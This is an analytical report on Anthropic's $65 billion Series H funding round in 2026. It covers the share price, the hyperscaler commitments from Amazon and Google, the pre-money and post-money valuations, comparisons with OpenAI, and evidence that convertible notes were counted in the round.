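Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. Anthropic sold more shares at the same price, although TechCrunch's sources had expected it to raise the price.

The price stayed the same partly because funding rounds usually set the price first. Reopening it in late May would have meant going back to four firms that had already accepted terms. But Anthropic had collected investors' requests at the end of April, two weeks before the reported agreement on terms. If TechCrunch's $50 billion figure was roughly right, the company knew about the demand when it accepted a $900 billion valuation and could have asked for a higher one.

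The lower price cost existing shareholders fairly little. At the post-money valuation of $965 billion, $65 billion buys 6.7% of the company. At $1.05 trillion, the value implied by the June bids, it would have bought 6.2%. The difference, about half a percent of the company, is worth between $5 billion and $6 billion. Most of the dilution came from the size of the round, since a $30 billion round would have given new investors only 3.2%. A company that expected to need far more computing could reasonably accept a slightly low price to raise a larger sum and close quickly.

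Anthropic was also about to offer shares to the public. The higher the price in the last private round, the more likely the public offering is to be priced below it, which would give the newest investors a loss and the company bad headlines. Rolfes's base case, published in June, put Anthropic's fair value at $550 billion to $875 billion, below the Series H valuation, while the optimistic case was $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. Investors who shared the base case would not have invested at a valuation above $900 billion, and some of those in the round may have been close to the most they would pay.

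Neither Anthropic nor its investors have explained why the price stayed where it was, so these reasons are all inferences. The April requests, which nobody has published, would help decide between them by showing how much of the $50 billion was still available at $1 trillion.

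## What was the $15 billion of previously committed money?

Anthropic's announcement had only one sentence about the $15 billion. In it, Anthropic described the money as "previously committed investments from hyperscalers" (very large cloud-computing companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and said $5 billion of it was from Amazon. Anthropic did not name the source of the other $10 billion or give the price any of the investors paid.

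Amazon bought Anthropic shares twice in the spring, for $5 billion each time, and only the second purchase was part of Series H. The $15 billion therefore doesn't include the $5 billion that Amazon agreed in April to invest at once. A reader could easily think it does, because The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation* called the money "previously announced", and Amazon's $5 billion and the $10 billion that Google agreed to invest in April add up to the same amount.

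### The April agreements

Amazon's agreement came first, on 20 April. Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more as the companies reached certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis based on filings and company statements instead of press reports. Anthropic in turn committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

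Ten days later, Amazon set out the terms in its quarterly regulatory filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026). The $20 billion is a facility, much like a credit line with conditions. Anthropic could draw nothing at the start. Parts of the money become available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and Anthropic decides whether to take them. For any money Anthropic draws, Amazon receives convertible notes or, once Anthropic has gone public, common stock. The facility expires 30 months after a public listing, so the November offering would keep it open until about May 2029.

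The milestones therefore depend on Amazon's deliveries, not Anthropic's sales. This makes commercial sense because Anthropic gets access to the money at about the time it has new capacity to pay for.

Amazon also disclosed an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future equity rounds, which matters more for Series H. Any money it invested this way would reduce the facility by the same amount.

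Google's agreement followed on 24 April. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Google was committing $10 billion in cash "now" at a $350 billion valuation and would invest another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. Rijo found in the exhibits to Anthropic's S-1 that the $30 billion depends on revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets themselves.

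| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 20 April | 24 April |
| Investment at once | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Possible further investment | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Main condition | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Anthropic meets performance targets |
| Maximum | $25 billion | $40 billion |

The maximum amounts the two companies offered in April add up to $65 billion. Series H is the same size by coincidence, which makes the two easy to confuse. Most of the money in Series H came from other investors, and Anthropic may never receive much of what the two companies offered.

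Google's agreement let it buy shares at the Series G price, set in February at a $350 billion pre-money valuation, while other investors were reportedly offering to invest at valuations of $800 billion or more. Google's $10 billion therefore bought about twice as many shares as it would have at $800 billion.

One guess is that Google and Anthropic had settled the price before those offers came in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) dates a related agreement between them to March. Another guess is that cheap shares were part of what Google got in exchange for supplying chips that Anthropic badly needed.

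### Amazon's two purchases

According to EconoTimes, Amazon's next quarterly report shows that the company invested $5 billion in Series G and $5 billion in Series H non-voting preferred stock during the three months to 30 June.

Amazon's April payment bought Series G shares. Anthropic had announced that round on 12 February, so the purchase came almost ten weeks after the round appeared to be over. Such a delay is unusual for a prominent investment, but many purchase agreements allow later closings within about that time.

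Amazon's Series H purchase came out of the $20 billion facility. AllMind quotes Amazon's statement that it had "exercised our option to participate in subsequent Anthropic equity financings". The purchase reduced the amount available under the facility to $15 billion, as the April terms provided.

Amazon's Series H investment was a different kind of transaction from a draw on the facility. Amazon decided to invest and received preferred shares, and its option did not depend on the delivery milestones. Anthropic decides when to make a draw, but it has to wait until Amazon has delivered capacity, and before a listing it issues convertible notes in return.

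"Previously committed" describes Amazon's $5 billion only loosely. Amazon had promised to make money available under certain conditions, but it had not promised to buy Series H shares and could have let the option go unused.

Amazon's agreement with OpenAI contains a firmer promise. Amazon reported that it had bought $15 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock in the first quarter and had agreed to buy $35 billion more. It can buy those shares whenever it likes, but must buy them if OpenAI meets specified milestones or goes public, subject to some conditions. Amazon had no such duty to buy Anthropic's Series H shares.

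Anthropic's wording is easier to defend if one looks at the most Amazon might invest under the April agreement, which stayed at $25 billion. Before Series H, Amazon had invested $5 billion and might provide $20 billion more. Afterward it had invested $10 billion and might provide $15 billion more. Series H turned $5 billion of possible future funding into cash for Anthropic, and Amazon received shares for it instead of notes.

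Amazon disclosed the option in the notes to its accounts on 30 April, two weeks before the Financial Times reported that big technology companies were not expected to participate in the round. Readers of those notes knew that Amazon could join and for how much, but not whether it would.

### Who supplied the other $10 billion?

In September, AllMind said that public documents did not establish the source of the remaining $10 billion. Google is the most likely source, partly because the alternatives are weak.

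Microsoft, the other obvious hyperscaler, committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, and the chip designer Nvidia committed up to $10 billion. Anthropic counted part of that money in Series G. Even if Microsoft had saved its whole commitment for Series H, it would have covered only half of the $10 billion in question. Nvidia could have covered the rest, but people do not usually call it a hyperscaler. Google's April agreement was large enough to supply the full amount.

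Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 30 June also gives some evidence. It reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, might still have to provide $20 billion to an unnamed private company, depending on "operational and financial milestones through 2030". Alphabet had reported no such commitment at the end of 2025. The description fits Anthropic, which Google had promised up to $30 billion in April on similar conditions. If Anthropic is the unnamed company, $10 billion of that promise was no longer outstanding by the end of June.

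Alphabet's spending also supports this. It bought $22.1 billion of non-marketable securities, mostly stakes in private companies, in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. A $10 billion payment in April and another $10 billion in Series H would be enough to explain the whole increase of almost $20 billion.

The money also seems to have gone into shares, since the total original cost of Alphabet's main group of private shareholdings rose by $19.2 billion over the half-year. This matters because the unnamed company could also receive funding as loans, which might not have counted toward Series H.

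On this reading, Google did the same thing as Amazon on a larger scale:

| | Amazon | Google, if Anthropic is the unnamed company |
|---|---|---|
| Further money offered in April | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Still outstanding on 30 June | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Reduction | $5 billion | $10 billion |

The reductions add up to $15 billion, the amount in Anthropic's announcement. The immediate April payments also add up to $15 billion, so the total alone doesn't identify which pair of payments Anthropic meant. Amazon's filing does, because it assigns the company's April payment to Series G. Anthropic could have counted Amazon's later payment and Google's earlier one in the same sentence, but that would be odd.

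The $20 billion in Alphabet's accounts has at least one other possible explanation. According to EconoTimes's account of the S-1, the March agreement allowed Google to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's common stock at the public offering price, and any purchase would reduce the funding left under a linked agreement. Alphabet may have left that $10 billion out of its commitments because the purchase was optional. In that case, Google might not have used any of the $30 billion by June.

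But then Alphabet would have spent about $12 billion on other private investments in six months, five times its total for the first half of 2025. A company of Alphabet's size could do that, but the simpler explanation is that Google made two $10 billion purchases. Neither the figures in Alphabet's accounts nor EconoTimes' report on the S-1 identifies Google as a Series H buyer.

### What price did the hyperscalers pay?

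The price matters because Anthropic announced a single post-money valuation of $965 billion. That figure adds $65 billion of new shares to a $900 billion pre-money valuation, which is valid only if all the buyers paid the same price per share.

Amazon very probably paid the full Series H price. The marketplace Forge lists Amazon among the investors in Series H-1, a class of shares priced at $589.01 each. At that price, $5 billion bought about 8.5 million shares, or 0.5% of the company. Five weeks earlier, the same sum had bought more than twice as many shares, assuming the Series G price hadn't changed since February.

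Amazon could have kept the $5 billion in the facility, so its willingness to pay the higher price is some evidence of its confidence in Anthropic. It is hard to know how much Amazon gave up by not waiting, because a draw would have given it convertible notes, and Rijo reports that Anthropic withheld several conversion prices from the public copies of its financing agreements.

Google's price is less certain. If Google bought separately in Series H, as Amazon did, it probably paid the same $589.01. If Anthropic instead counted Google's April investment in Series H, Google would have paid the February price, and the headline valuation would need to be adjusted.

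The rise in Anthropic's share price gives an estimate of that adjustment. After Series G, all of Anthropic's shares were worth $380 billion at the February price, and Amazon's April purchase brought that to $385 billion. Series H valued the same shares at $900 billion, about 2.3 times as much. (This ignores any other shares Anthropic issued in the meantime.) Google's $10 billion would therefore have bought shares worth about $23 billion at the Series H price. Adding those shares and the $55 billion from everyone else to the $900 billion gives a post-money valuation of about $978 billion.

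Anthropic announced a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which suggests that nobody received $10 billion of stock at the February price. The evidence is fairly good because the Financial Times reported the $900 billion pre-money figure two weeks before the announcement, so it was not calculated from Anthropic's announced numbers. It is not conclusive, because a gap of $13 billion is only 1.3% of the total and the $900 billion may have been rounded.

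Committed money sometimes buys shares at a price set when the commitment was made, even if the company's value has since changed. For example, if some of Amazon's conditions for buying OpenAI shares are met only after OpenAI goes public, Amazon will buy common stock at the same effective price as the preferred shares it bought earlier. Forge attributes less than two-thirds of the $65 billion to Series H-1, so Anthropic may also have issued other Series H shares at different prices.

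### Should committed money count toward a round?

The case for including the $15 billion is that Anthropic sold shares for it. Amazon's filing confirms this for $5 billion, and Anthropic's announcement implies it for the rest. Those shares diluted existing shareholders just as much as the ones Sequoia bought. If all the Series H buyers paid the same price, they received 6.7% of the company. Leaving out the hyperscalers would lower that figure to 5.2% and understate the dilution.

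Counting the money when it arrives is also more cautious than counting it when a company promises it. Amazon's "up to $20 billion" in April was mostly a possibility. If Anthropic had counted the whole sum then, it would have claimed money it had no right to draw yet and might never want.

The argument against counting this money in the total is that people read the size of a round as a measure of demand. Investors who heard that Anthropic had raised $65 billion would probably conclude that buyers had just come forward with all of it, when part had been available under agreements that were already public. The hyperscalers' investment is also weak evidence of whether the price was right, since the four lead investors had negotiated the price and Amazon's option only let it join the round.

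Adding the April maximum of $65 billion to the Series H total of $65 billion gives $130 billion, but this could count the previously committed $15 billion twice. If all of it came out of the further money that Amazon and Google had offered, the correct maximum is $115 billion.

The concern about circular trading applies to the hyperscalers as well as the memory makers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. Spread evenly, that is about $920 million a month, so Anthropic's AWS bills would exceed Amazon's $5 billion in less than six months. Amazon can also profit from selling Claude to its own customers, since marketplaces run by cloud providers brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

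Because of these objections, the earlier estimate of 67% growth compares the reported $30 billion with only the $50 billion from other investors. $65 billion is still the correct total for the round.

Even that figure is debatable, because Amazon chose to buy Series H shares when it could have declined. It also apparently paid the new price, so one could reasonably count its $5 billion as new money. New money would then total $55 billion, 83% more than the $30 billion plan. The argument against counting it is that Amazon moved the money within an existing agreement and did not raise its maximum investment. The same question applies to the other $10 billion, but answering it would require knowing whether the investor had a choice.

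Readers could separate the previously committed $15 billion from the rest using the body of Anthropic's announcement, but the headline gave only the $65 billion total. Anyone who took that total for new money would have overestimated the other investors' $50 billion by 30%.

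## How do the $900 billion and $965 billion valuations fit together?

The $900 billion and $965 billion valuations reflect the same price. The Financial Times reported the pre-money valuation of $900 billion on 14 May. Adding the $65 billion raised gives the post-money valuation of $965 billion, which Anthropic announced on 28 May.

The headline figure therefore rose from $900 billion to $965 billion without investors repricing the existing business. If they had valued that business at $965 billion in late May, the post-money valuation would have been $1.03 trillion. Some investors might well have paid more. Quartz reported that at least one institution willing to invest up to $5 billion could not get a meeting with Krishna Rao, the finance chief.

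Existing shareholders gave up a larger percentage of the company in the bigger round, but their shares were worth the same.

| | $30 billion round | $65 billion round |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $900 billion | $900 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $930 billion | $965 billion |
| New investors' share | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Stake of a holder who had 1% | 0.968% | 0.933% |
| Value of that stake | $9 billion | $9 billion |

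The difference between the two stakes matters only if the company's value changes later. At a value of $2 trillion, a 0.968% stake would be worth $19.4 billion and a 0.933% stake $18.7 billion. But the larger round gives Anthropic another $35 billion to spend. The holder has a more valuable stake after the larger round if that money raises the later value by more than about 3.8%, to roughly $2.08 trillion.

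If the parties had instead fixed the post-money valuation at $930 billion, the larger round would have cut the value of the same stake to $8.65 billion.

The larger round also slightly reduced the share of the company that each new investor got for its money. An investment of $2 billion bought 0.207% instead of 0.215%. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) reported that each of the four lead investors had put in more than $2 billion, where Bloomberg's 22 May story had given "roughly $2 billion".

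According to the same article, Google had contributed several billion dollars under a previously announced commitment, so at least part of the $10 billion that Anthropic left unattributed came from Google. The article doesn't give the price Google paid per share, and the calculation here is based on the assumption that every buyer paid the same price.

### How outlets labeled the figures

Before the round closed, reporters who specified whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money mostly gave the pre-money figure. Bloomberg did so on 12 May and the Financial Times on 14 May. On 27 May, Aesop Academy (2026), a small website, calculated that a $30 billion round would put the post-money valuation near $930 billion.

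After the round closed, most reports switched to the post-money valuation, which Anthropic had used in its announcement. Babu and Seetharaman (2026) used the term "post-money" in their Reuters story, *Anthropic's valuation surges to $965 billion, surpassing OpenAI*, and so did the payments news site PYMNTS in *Anthropic Becomes World's Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion*. Anthropic's law firm, Orrick, put it in the title of its notice, *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H at $965B Post-Money Valuation* (2026).

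The New York Times was an exception, giving only the $900 billion valuation "before the inclusion of the new capital" (Isaac and Metz, 2026). Pequeño's *Anthropic Surpasses OpenAI as Most Valuable AI Startup with $900 Billion Valuation* gave both figures, which was the most useful choice for readers who had followed the story since April.

Other outlets, including the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*), Fortune (Roytburg) and the news site Semafor, wrote only "valuation", without specifying pre-money or post-money. The omission matters little in a story about Anthropic alone, because a reader who knows that the $965 billion figure came from the company's announcement can check there.

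The valuation probably switched from pre-money to post-money because the figures came from different sources. Nobody knows a round's final size while it is still open, so people close to the talks can be confident only about the pre-money valuation. A company announcing a finished round knows the total, and the post-money figure is also more impressive.

Bloomberg labeled its figures correctly both times, but its headlines went from "$900 Billion Value" on 12 May to "$965 Billion Valuation" on 28 May, which would look like a 7% increase in 16 days to someone who read only the headlines. The New York Times's coverage could look like a drop in the valuation, because it reported up to $950 billion on 12 May and $900 billion in a later story. The later story also makes it more likely that the $950 billion was a post-money figure.

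A few writers mislabeled the $900 billion valuation or got the arithmetic wrong. In the *Wave Theory Notes* newsletter for 18 to 24 May, vascoyaps described a round of roughly $30 billion at a *post-money* valuation above $900 billion. At exactly $900 billion, the pre-money valuation would be $870 billion. A reader who later subtracted $65 billion from $965 billion to get $900 billion would have concluded that the pre-money valuation had risen by 3% within days.

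On 15 May, the blogger Tran (2026) gave the correct pre-money valuation of $900 billion but wrote that the post-money valuation "clears the trillion-dollar line". This was wrong, because Anthropic would have had to raise $100 billion to reach $1 trillion, more than three times the reported target. Even after the round grew to $65 billion, the post-money valuation was $35 billion short of $1 trillion.

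### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the most valuable AI start-up until Series H. Its latest round had also produced two valuations, both of which OpenAI published itself. On 27 February, it announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion and said it expected more investors to join (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). On 31 March, it closed the round with $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026).

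OpenAI had also enlarged its round without changing its pre-money valuation. In February, its post-money valuation was $840 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* (2026). A month later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported the larger round. Subtracting $122 billion from $852 billion gives the same $730 billion pre-money valuation. The valuation in the headlines rose 17% only because the round grew by $12 billion and the second headline used the post-money figure instead of the pre-money one.

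Each company has two figures, so writers could compare the companies in four ways. The table also includes the $930 billion valuation that Anthropic would have reached with a $30 billion round. Valuations are in billions of dollars.

| Anthropic | OpenAI | Basis | Anthropic's lead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 965 | 852 | both post-money | 113 (13%) | Babu and Seetharaman |
| 930 | 852 | both post-money, planned round | 78 (9%) | Aesop Academy |
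| 900 | 730 | both pre-money | 170 (23%) | Isaac and Metz |
| 900 | 852 | pre-money against post-money | 48 (6%) | Quartz, mid-May |
| 965 | 730 | post-money against pre-money | 235 (32%) | Semafor |

Anthropic is ahead in every row, so the mixed comparisons changed the size of its lead but not the ranking. Quartz's comparison in mid-May showed Anthropic barely ahead, while Semafor's two weeks later showed it ahead by almost a third. The Decoder's *Anthropic's $900 billion valuation would make it more valuable than OpenAI* made the same comparison as Quartz.

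Invezz's *The new AI king* (2026) first put OpenAI's March valuation at $852 billion, then a few paragraphs later gave the company's valuation in the $122 billion round as $730 billion. Without the labels "post-money" for the first figure and "pre-money" for the second, they look like two different events or a mistake.

Semafor's is the riskier of the two mixed comparisons because it counts Anthropic's new money but not OpenAI's, so Anthropic could come out ahead even if it were the less valuable company. Had Anthropic raised $65 billion at a pre-money valuation of $700 billion, its post-money valuation of $765 billion would have been higher than OpenAI's pre-money $730 billion, although Anthropic would have been behind with both companies measured pre-money or both post-money. Comparing Anthropic's pre-money valuation with OpenAI's post-money valuation is stricter, because it leaves out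 Anthropic's new money and includes OpenAI's. Anthropic was ahead on that comparison before anyone knew how much it would raise.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 13% when both valuations are post-money and 23% when both are pre-money, because OpenAI raised $57 billion more than Anthropic. The post-money figures are better for comparing what the companies were worth after their rounds, since the cash raised belongs to the company, while the pre-money figures are better for comparing how investors valued the businesses before the new money arrived.

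OpenAI's post-money valuation includes all $122 billion of what it described as "committed capital", $35 billion of which Amazon had promised only on certain conditions. Without that $35 billion, OpenAI's post-money valuation would have been $817 billion and Anthropic's lead would have been 18%. The pre-money comparison doesn't depend on whether the conditional money is counted.

If the price had been a little lower, whether Anthropic ranked above OpenAI could have depended on whether their valuations were compared pre-money or post-money. Suppose Anthropic had accepted the lowest of the April offers that TechCrunch reported, $50 billion at an $850 billion valuation, and that valuation was post-money. Anthropic would have been just behind OpenAI on post-money valuation, at $850 billion against $852 billion, but ahead on pre-money valuation, at $800 billion against $730 billion.

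Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Now Worth More Than OpenAI* raised a different objection, that OpenAI's valuation came from a round two months older than Anthropic's. The gap was actually 90 days, from OpenAI's announcement of its $730 billion price on 27 February to the close of Series H. AI company valuations were rising quickly that spring, so a new OpenAI round in May might have produced a higher figure.

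Gizmodo also reported some evidence that the difference in dates did not create Anthropic's lead. In April, estimates on the private-share marketplace Forge put Anthropic at around $1 trillion and OpenAI at $880 billion. Both estimates come from a thin market, but they give Anthropic a lead of about 14%, close to its lead in the post-money comparison.

Investors also paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for each dollar of OpenAI's. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March, a run rate of $24 billion, so its valuation was 30 times run-rate revenue before the new money and 36 times after it. Anthropic's multiples in May were 19 and 21. By late May OpenAI's run rate had passed $30 billion, according to a report in The Information that Invezz cites, which would lower its multiples to about 24 and 28. Anthropic's multiple is still lower even if its post-money valuation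 is compared with OpenAI's pre-money valuation. Quartz cautioned that the two companies account for revenue differently, so the gap is approximate.

### How much did Anthropic's value grow after February?

Series G, the February round, also had two valuations, $350 billion pre-money and $380 billion post-money, and coverage of Series H used both. Quartz used $350 billion in mid-May and $380 billion on 28 May. Both figures were correct, but Quartz did not explain the change.

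The choice affects how fast Anthropic seems to have grown. Three calculations are possible with the figures that outlets used:

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $965 billion ÷ $380 billion | 2.54 | growth in the headline, post-money valuation |
| $900 billion ÷ $380 billion | 2.37 | approximate gain on a share held since Series G |
| $900 billion ÷ $350 billion | 2.57 | growth in the pre-money valuation |

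The first multiple is right for the company as a whole, including the cash it raised. It is too high for an existing shareholder, because the $65 billion from new investors bought new shares without making the old ones more valuable.

A shareholder's gain between the two rounds is the change from the valuation just after Series G to the valuation just before Series H. When Series G closed, all of Anthropic's shares were worth $380 billion at that round's price. Just before the Series H money came in, the existing shares were worth $900 billion. An investor who put $1 billion into Series G would therefore have held about $2.37 billion of stock in May. Using the $965 billion valuation, which includes the $65 billion of new money, would overstate the holding by about $170 million.

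This calculation correctly compares a pre-money figure with a post-money one, because it tracks the value of the same shares over time. Mixing the two was a mistake in the OpenAI comparison. Isaac and Metz used these two figures when they wrote that the round had taken Anthropic to "nearly two and a half times" its February valuation. The newsletter Market Briefs gave a more exact multiple of nearly 2.4.

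The 2.37 multiple is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic issued more shares between the rounds. Counting Amazon's April purchase lowers it to 2.34. If Google also spent its $10 billion that month on new shares at the February price, the multiple was about 2.28. Any other new shares not included in the February count would lower it a little further.

The third multiple, 2.57, uses the same basis for both rounds but doesn't measure a shareholder's gain, because the $900 billion includes whatever Anthropic still had of the $30 billion it raised in Series G, while the $350 billion excludes that money. The Decoder called this increase "nearly triple", which somewhat overstates it.

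Wording affected how large the increase sounded more than the choice of basis did. Invezz wrote that the round had "nearly tripled" Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion, while Babu and Seetharaman of Reuters wrote that the same increase had "more than doubled" it. "More than doubled" is accurate for every multiple above, including the lowest estimate of the gain on a share.

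## What do share data and later filings show about the price?

Series H had a headline price of $589.01 a share, but Forge divides the round into four parts, two of which have much lower prices. Multiplying the number of shares in each part by their price gives the amount for that part.

| Part | Shares | Price per share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | 70.1 million | $589.01 | $41.3 billion |
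| H-2 | 30.9 million | $589.01 | $18.2 billion |
| H-3 | 92.8 million | $20.93 | $1.9 billion |
| H-4 | 70.7 million | $50.48 | $3.6 billion |
| Total | 264.4 million | | $65.0 billion |

The two cheap parts make up 62% of the shares but less than 9% of the money. Their 163 million shares cost about $5.5 billion and would be worth $96 billion at $589.01 each. Anthropic had more buyers than it planned for and would not have sold new stock at $20.93, so the people entitled to these shares almost certainly gained the right to their price years earlier. Convertible notes are the most likely source of that right.

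### Evidence that the cheap shares came from notes

The H-4 price of $50.48 is 90% of $56.09, the price of Series E in March 2025. Lenders who hold convertible notes can often convert them to shares at a similar discount to the next round's price. Forge lists other shares with the same 10% discount, including a small part of Series G ($233.22, compared with a main price of $259.14) and part of Series D ($27, compared with $30).

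The H-3 price of $20.93 also appears in Series E, F and G, and it is not a round fraction of any earlier price. New investors would not have paid the same price in all four rounds while the main price rose tenfold. A note with a capped conversion price would produce this pattern if its holders converted a portion at each round.

Companies also usually issue such shares in separate sub-series. If noteholders who had paid $20.93 a share received ordinary Series H stock, they could claim $589.01 per share in a sale of the company, so lawyers create a parallel series with otherwise the same rights but a smaller claim.

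Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute most of a $5.6 billion gain in 2025 to some of its Anthropic notes, which it converted to preferred stock that year. Amazon converted more in the first quarter of 2026, around the time of Series G, and that quarter's figures allow a rough estimate of the conversion price.

According to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), the recorded value of Amazon's nonvoting preferred stock rose from about $14.8 billion to $32.0 billion in the quarter. Of that increase, $12.3 billion came from a higher share price and $4.9 billion from newly converted notes. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's total gain on Anthropic that quarter was $16.8 billion, so the conversion accounted for $4.5 billion of the gain. The notes had therefore cost about $0.4 billion, or 8% of the value of the shares they became, which is about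 $21 a share at the Series G price.

That is very close to $20.93, but because Amazon's figures are rounded, the actual number could be anywhere from about $11 to $31. The share counts also don't quite match, since Amazon's $4.9 billion would be 19 million shares at the Series G price and Forge lists only 15 million discounted shares in that round.

Another clue is that the cheap shares, priced at $20.93 and $50.48, cost about $8.6 billion in total across all rounds. Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025, according to EconoTimes, and interest could account for the other $0.6 billion. Other lenders may hold some of these notes, though. Forge prints the same list of investors beside all four parts of Series H, so the list doesn't show who was entitled to the cheap shares, and Amazon's name beside H-1 is weak evidence that it paid $589.01 a share for its $5 billion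 purchase.

Taken together, this makes note conversion very likely, but it remains an inference, because Anthropic withheld several of the conversion prices, as Rijo found.

### Had Anthropic issued the shares?

Forge labels its share counts "Shares Outstanding", but according to a footnote, it estimates valuations from certificates of incorporation. A certificate sets the maximum number of shares a company may issue, which can be higher than the number it has issued.

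Series G shows that Forge's counts are out of date. Amazon bought $5 billion of Series G stock in April, which should have brought the round to $35 billion, but Forge still lists $30.0 billion, the total Anthropic announced in February. So its figures probably come from the certificate Anthropic filed for each round and leave out later purchases.

The parts of most rounds add up to the announced totals only if the cheap shares are included:

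| Round | Parts at the full price | Cheaper parts | Sum | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | $2.9 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Series F | $12.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $13.0 billion | $13 billion |
| Series G | $29.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $30.0 billion | $30 billion |
| Series H | $59.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $65.0 billion | $65 billion |

The Series H sum is within $400,000 of $65 billion, which is far too close to be a coincidence. Series F and G match almost as well, so Anthropic seems to have counted old notes in its headline totals for at least three rounds. Series E doesn't fit, because its parts add up to $1 billion more than Anthropic announced. The company may have authorized extra shares in that round or left some of the notes out of its announcement.

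Amazon's second-quarter results suggest that Anthropic had authorized many of the cheap shares but not yet issued them. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the three months to 30 June, mostly from Anthropic. Of that, $50.5 billion came from revaluing preferred stock it already held, leaving $2.9 billion. Amazon would gain about $539 on each share it converted from a note at $50.48 when the stock was worth $589.01, so $2.9 billion would account for only about 5 million of the 163 million cheap shares.

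Either other lenders were entitled to nearly all of the reserved shares, or Amazon's notes were still outstanding at the end of June. The second is more likely because the total cost closely matches Amazon's notes. In that case, Anthropic would have reserved the shares in May for a later conversion. In late October, Mowshowitz described the notes as "already de facto converted". According to AllMind, Amazon's remaining notes were in any case due to become nonvoting common stock at the public offering.

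### How much of the $65 billion was new cash?

If the $5.5 billion was old notes, Anthropic had received that money long before May 2026, and the round would have brought in $59.5 billion of cash at $589.01 a share.

The notes were probably separate from the $15 billion of previously committed money. Amazon paid its $5 billion in cash, and the investor behind the other $10 billion, probably Google, also appears to have paid cash in 2026. The notes would therefore be part of the $50 billion from other investors, leaving about $44.5 billion in new cash.

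New cash therefore exceeded the reported $30 billion target by 48%, so the earlier estimate of 67% is too high. This assumes the target included no notes. If Anthropic had planned from the start to count the same $5.5 billion of notes, it was seeking $24.5 billion of new cash, and the increase was 82%.

Forge's data may also show roughly who supplied the cash. H-1 and H-2 have the same price, so they probably differ in something else, such as voting rights. Amazon's Series H shares are nonvoting. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its nonvoting common stock as "primarily strategic business partners". If H-2 was the nonvoting part, the hyperscalers' $15 billion would make up most of its $18.2 billion, and the three memory chip makers could plausibly have supplied the remaining $3.2 billion.

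If that guess is right, the $41.3 billion in H-1 came from the financial investors. Without the four leads' reported $8 billion, the other 24 named firms would have invested an average of $1.4 billion each. That is somewhat easier to believe than the earlier average of $1.6 billion, which came from splitting the remaining new money evenly, because most of these firms did not lead the round.

### How many shares does $965 billion cover?

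Dividing $965 billion by $589.01 gives 1.638 billion fully diluted shares. The preferred shares listed on Forge's page, from Series A to Series H, add up to about 903 million. The remaining 735 million or so would be founders' and employees' stock, options, and shares that Forge omits, such as those Amazon bought in April.

The share price is also a better measure of how much an investor gained after Series G. It rose from $259.14 to $589.01, or 2.27 times its earlier level. Estimates based on valuations alone ranged from 2.28 to 2.37 times. The lowest assumed that Google had bought $10 billion of new shares in April at the February price, and its closeness to the actual increase is some evidence that Google did.

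The converted notes make the headline valuation harder to interpret because each dollar of old debt converts into far more shares than a dollar of new cash buys. At $589.01 a share, the noteholders' $5.5 billion would have bought 9 million shares. At the older, lower prices, it converts into 163 million, about 10% of the company. The new cash bought 101 million shares, or 6.2%. Someone who divided all the shares labeled Series H by the total would conclude that the round had sold 16% of Anthropic instead of 6.7%.

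The post-money valuation depends on whether the $900 billion pre-money figure already covered the noteholders' shares:

| Treatment of the noteholders' shares | Shares after the round | Value at $589.01 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: add $65 billion to $900 billion | 1.638 billion | $965 billion |
| Already in the pre-money count | 1.629 billion | $959.5 billion |
| Missing from the pre-money count | 1.792 billion | $1,056 billion |

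If the pre-money count included them, adding the full $65 billion counts the notes twice, but the error is only $5.5 billion. The $965 billion may also have been exact, with the existing shares worth $905.5 billion, which would agree with Bloomberg's "more than $900 billion". If the count left them out, the headline valuation was about $91 billion too low and Anthropic was already worth more than $1 trillion in May.

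The small error is more likely. A fully diluted count normally includes such shares, and investors buying in at a $900 billion valuation would have insisted on knowing about a claim to a tenth of the company. The public offering also supports the small error. At the offering price, the share count behind the headline implies a value of about $1.48 trillion, and the highest count in the table implies about $1.61 trillion. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported $1.5 trillion, which is closer to the lower figure. But AP may have left out employees' options, as many calculations of market value do, which would make this comparison weaker evidence.

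### Amazon's $50.5 billion gain

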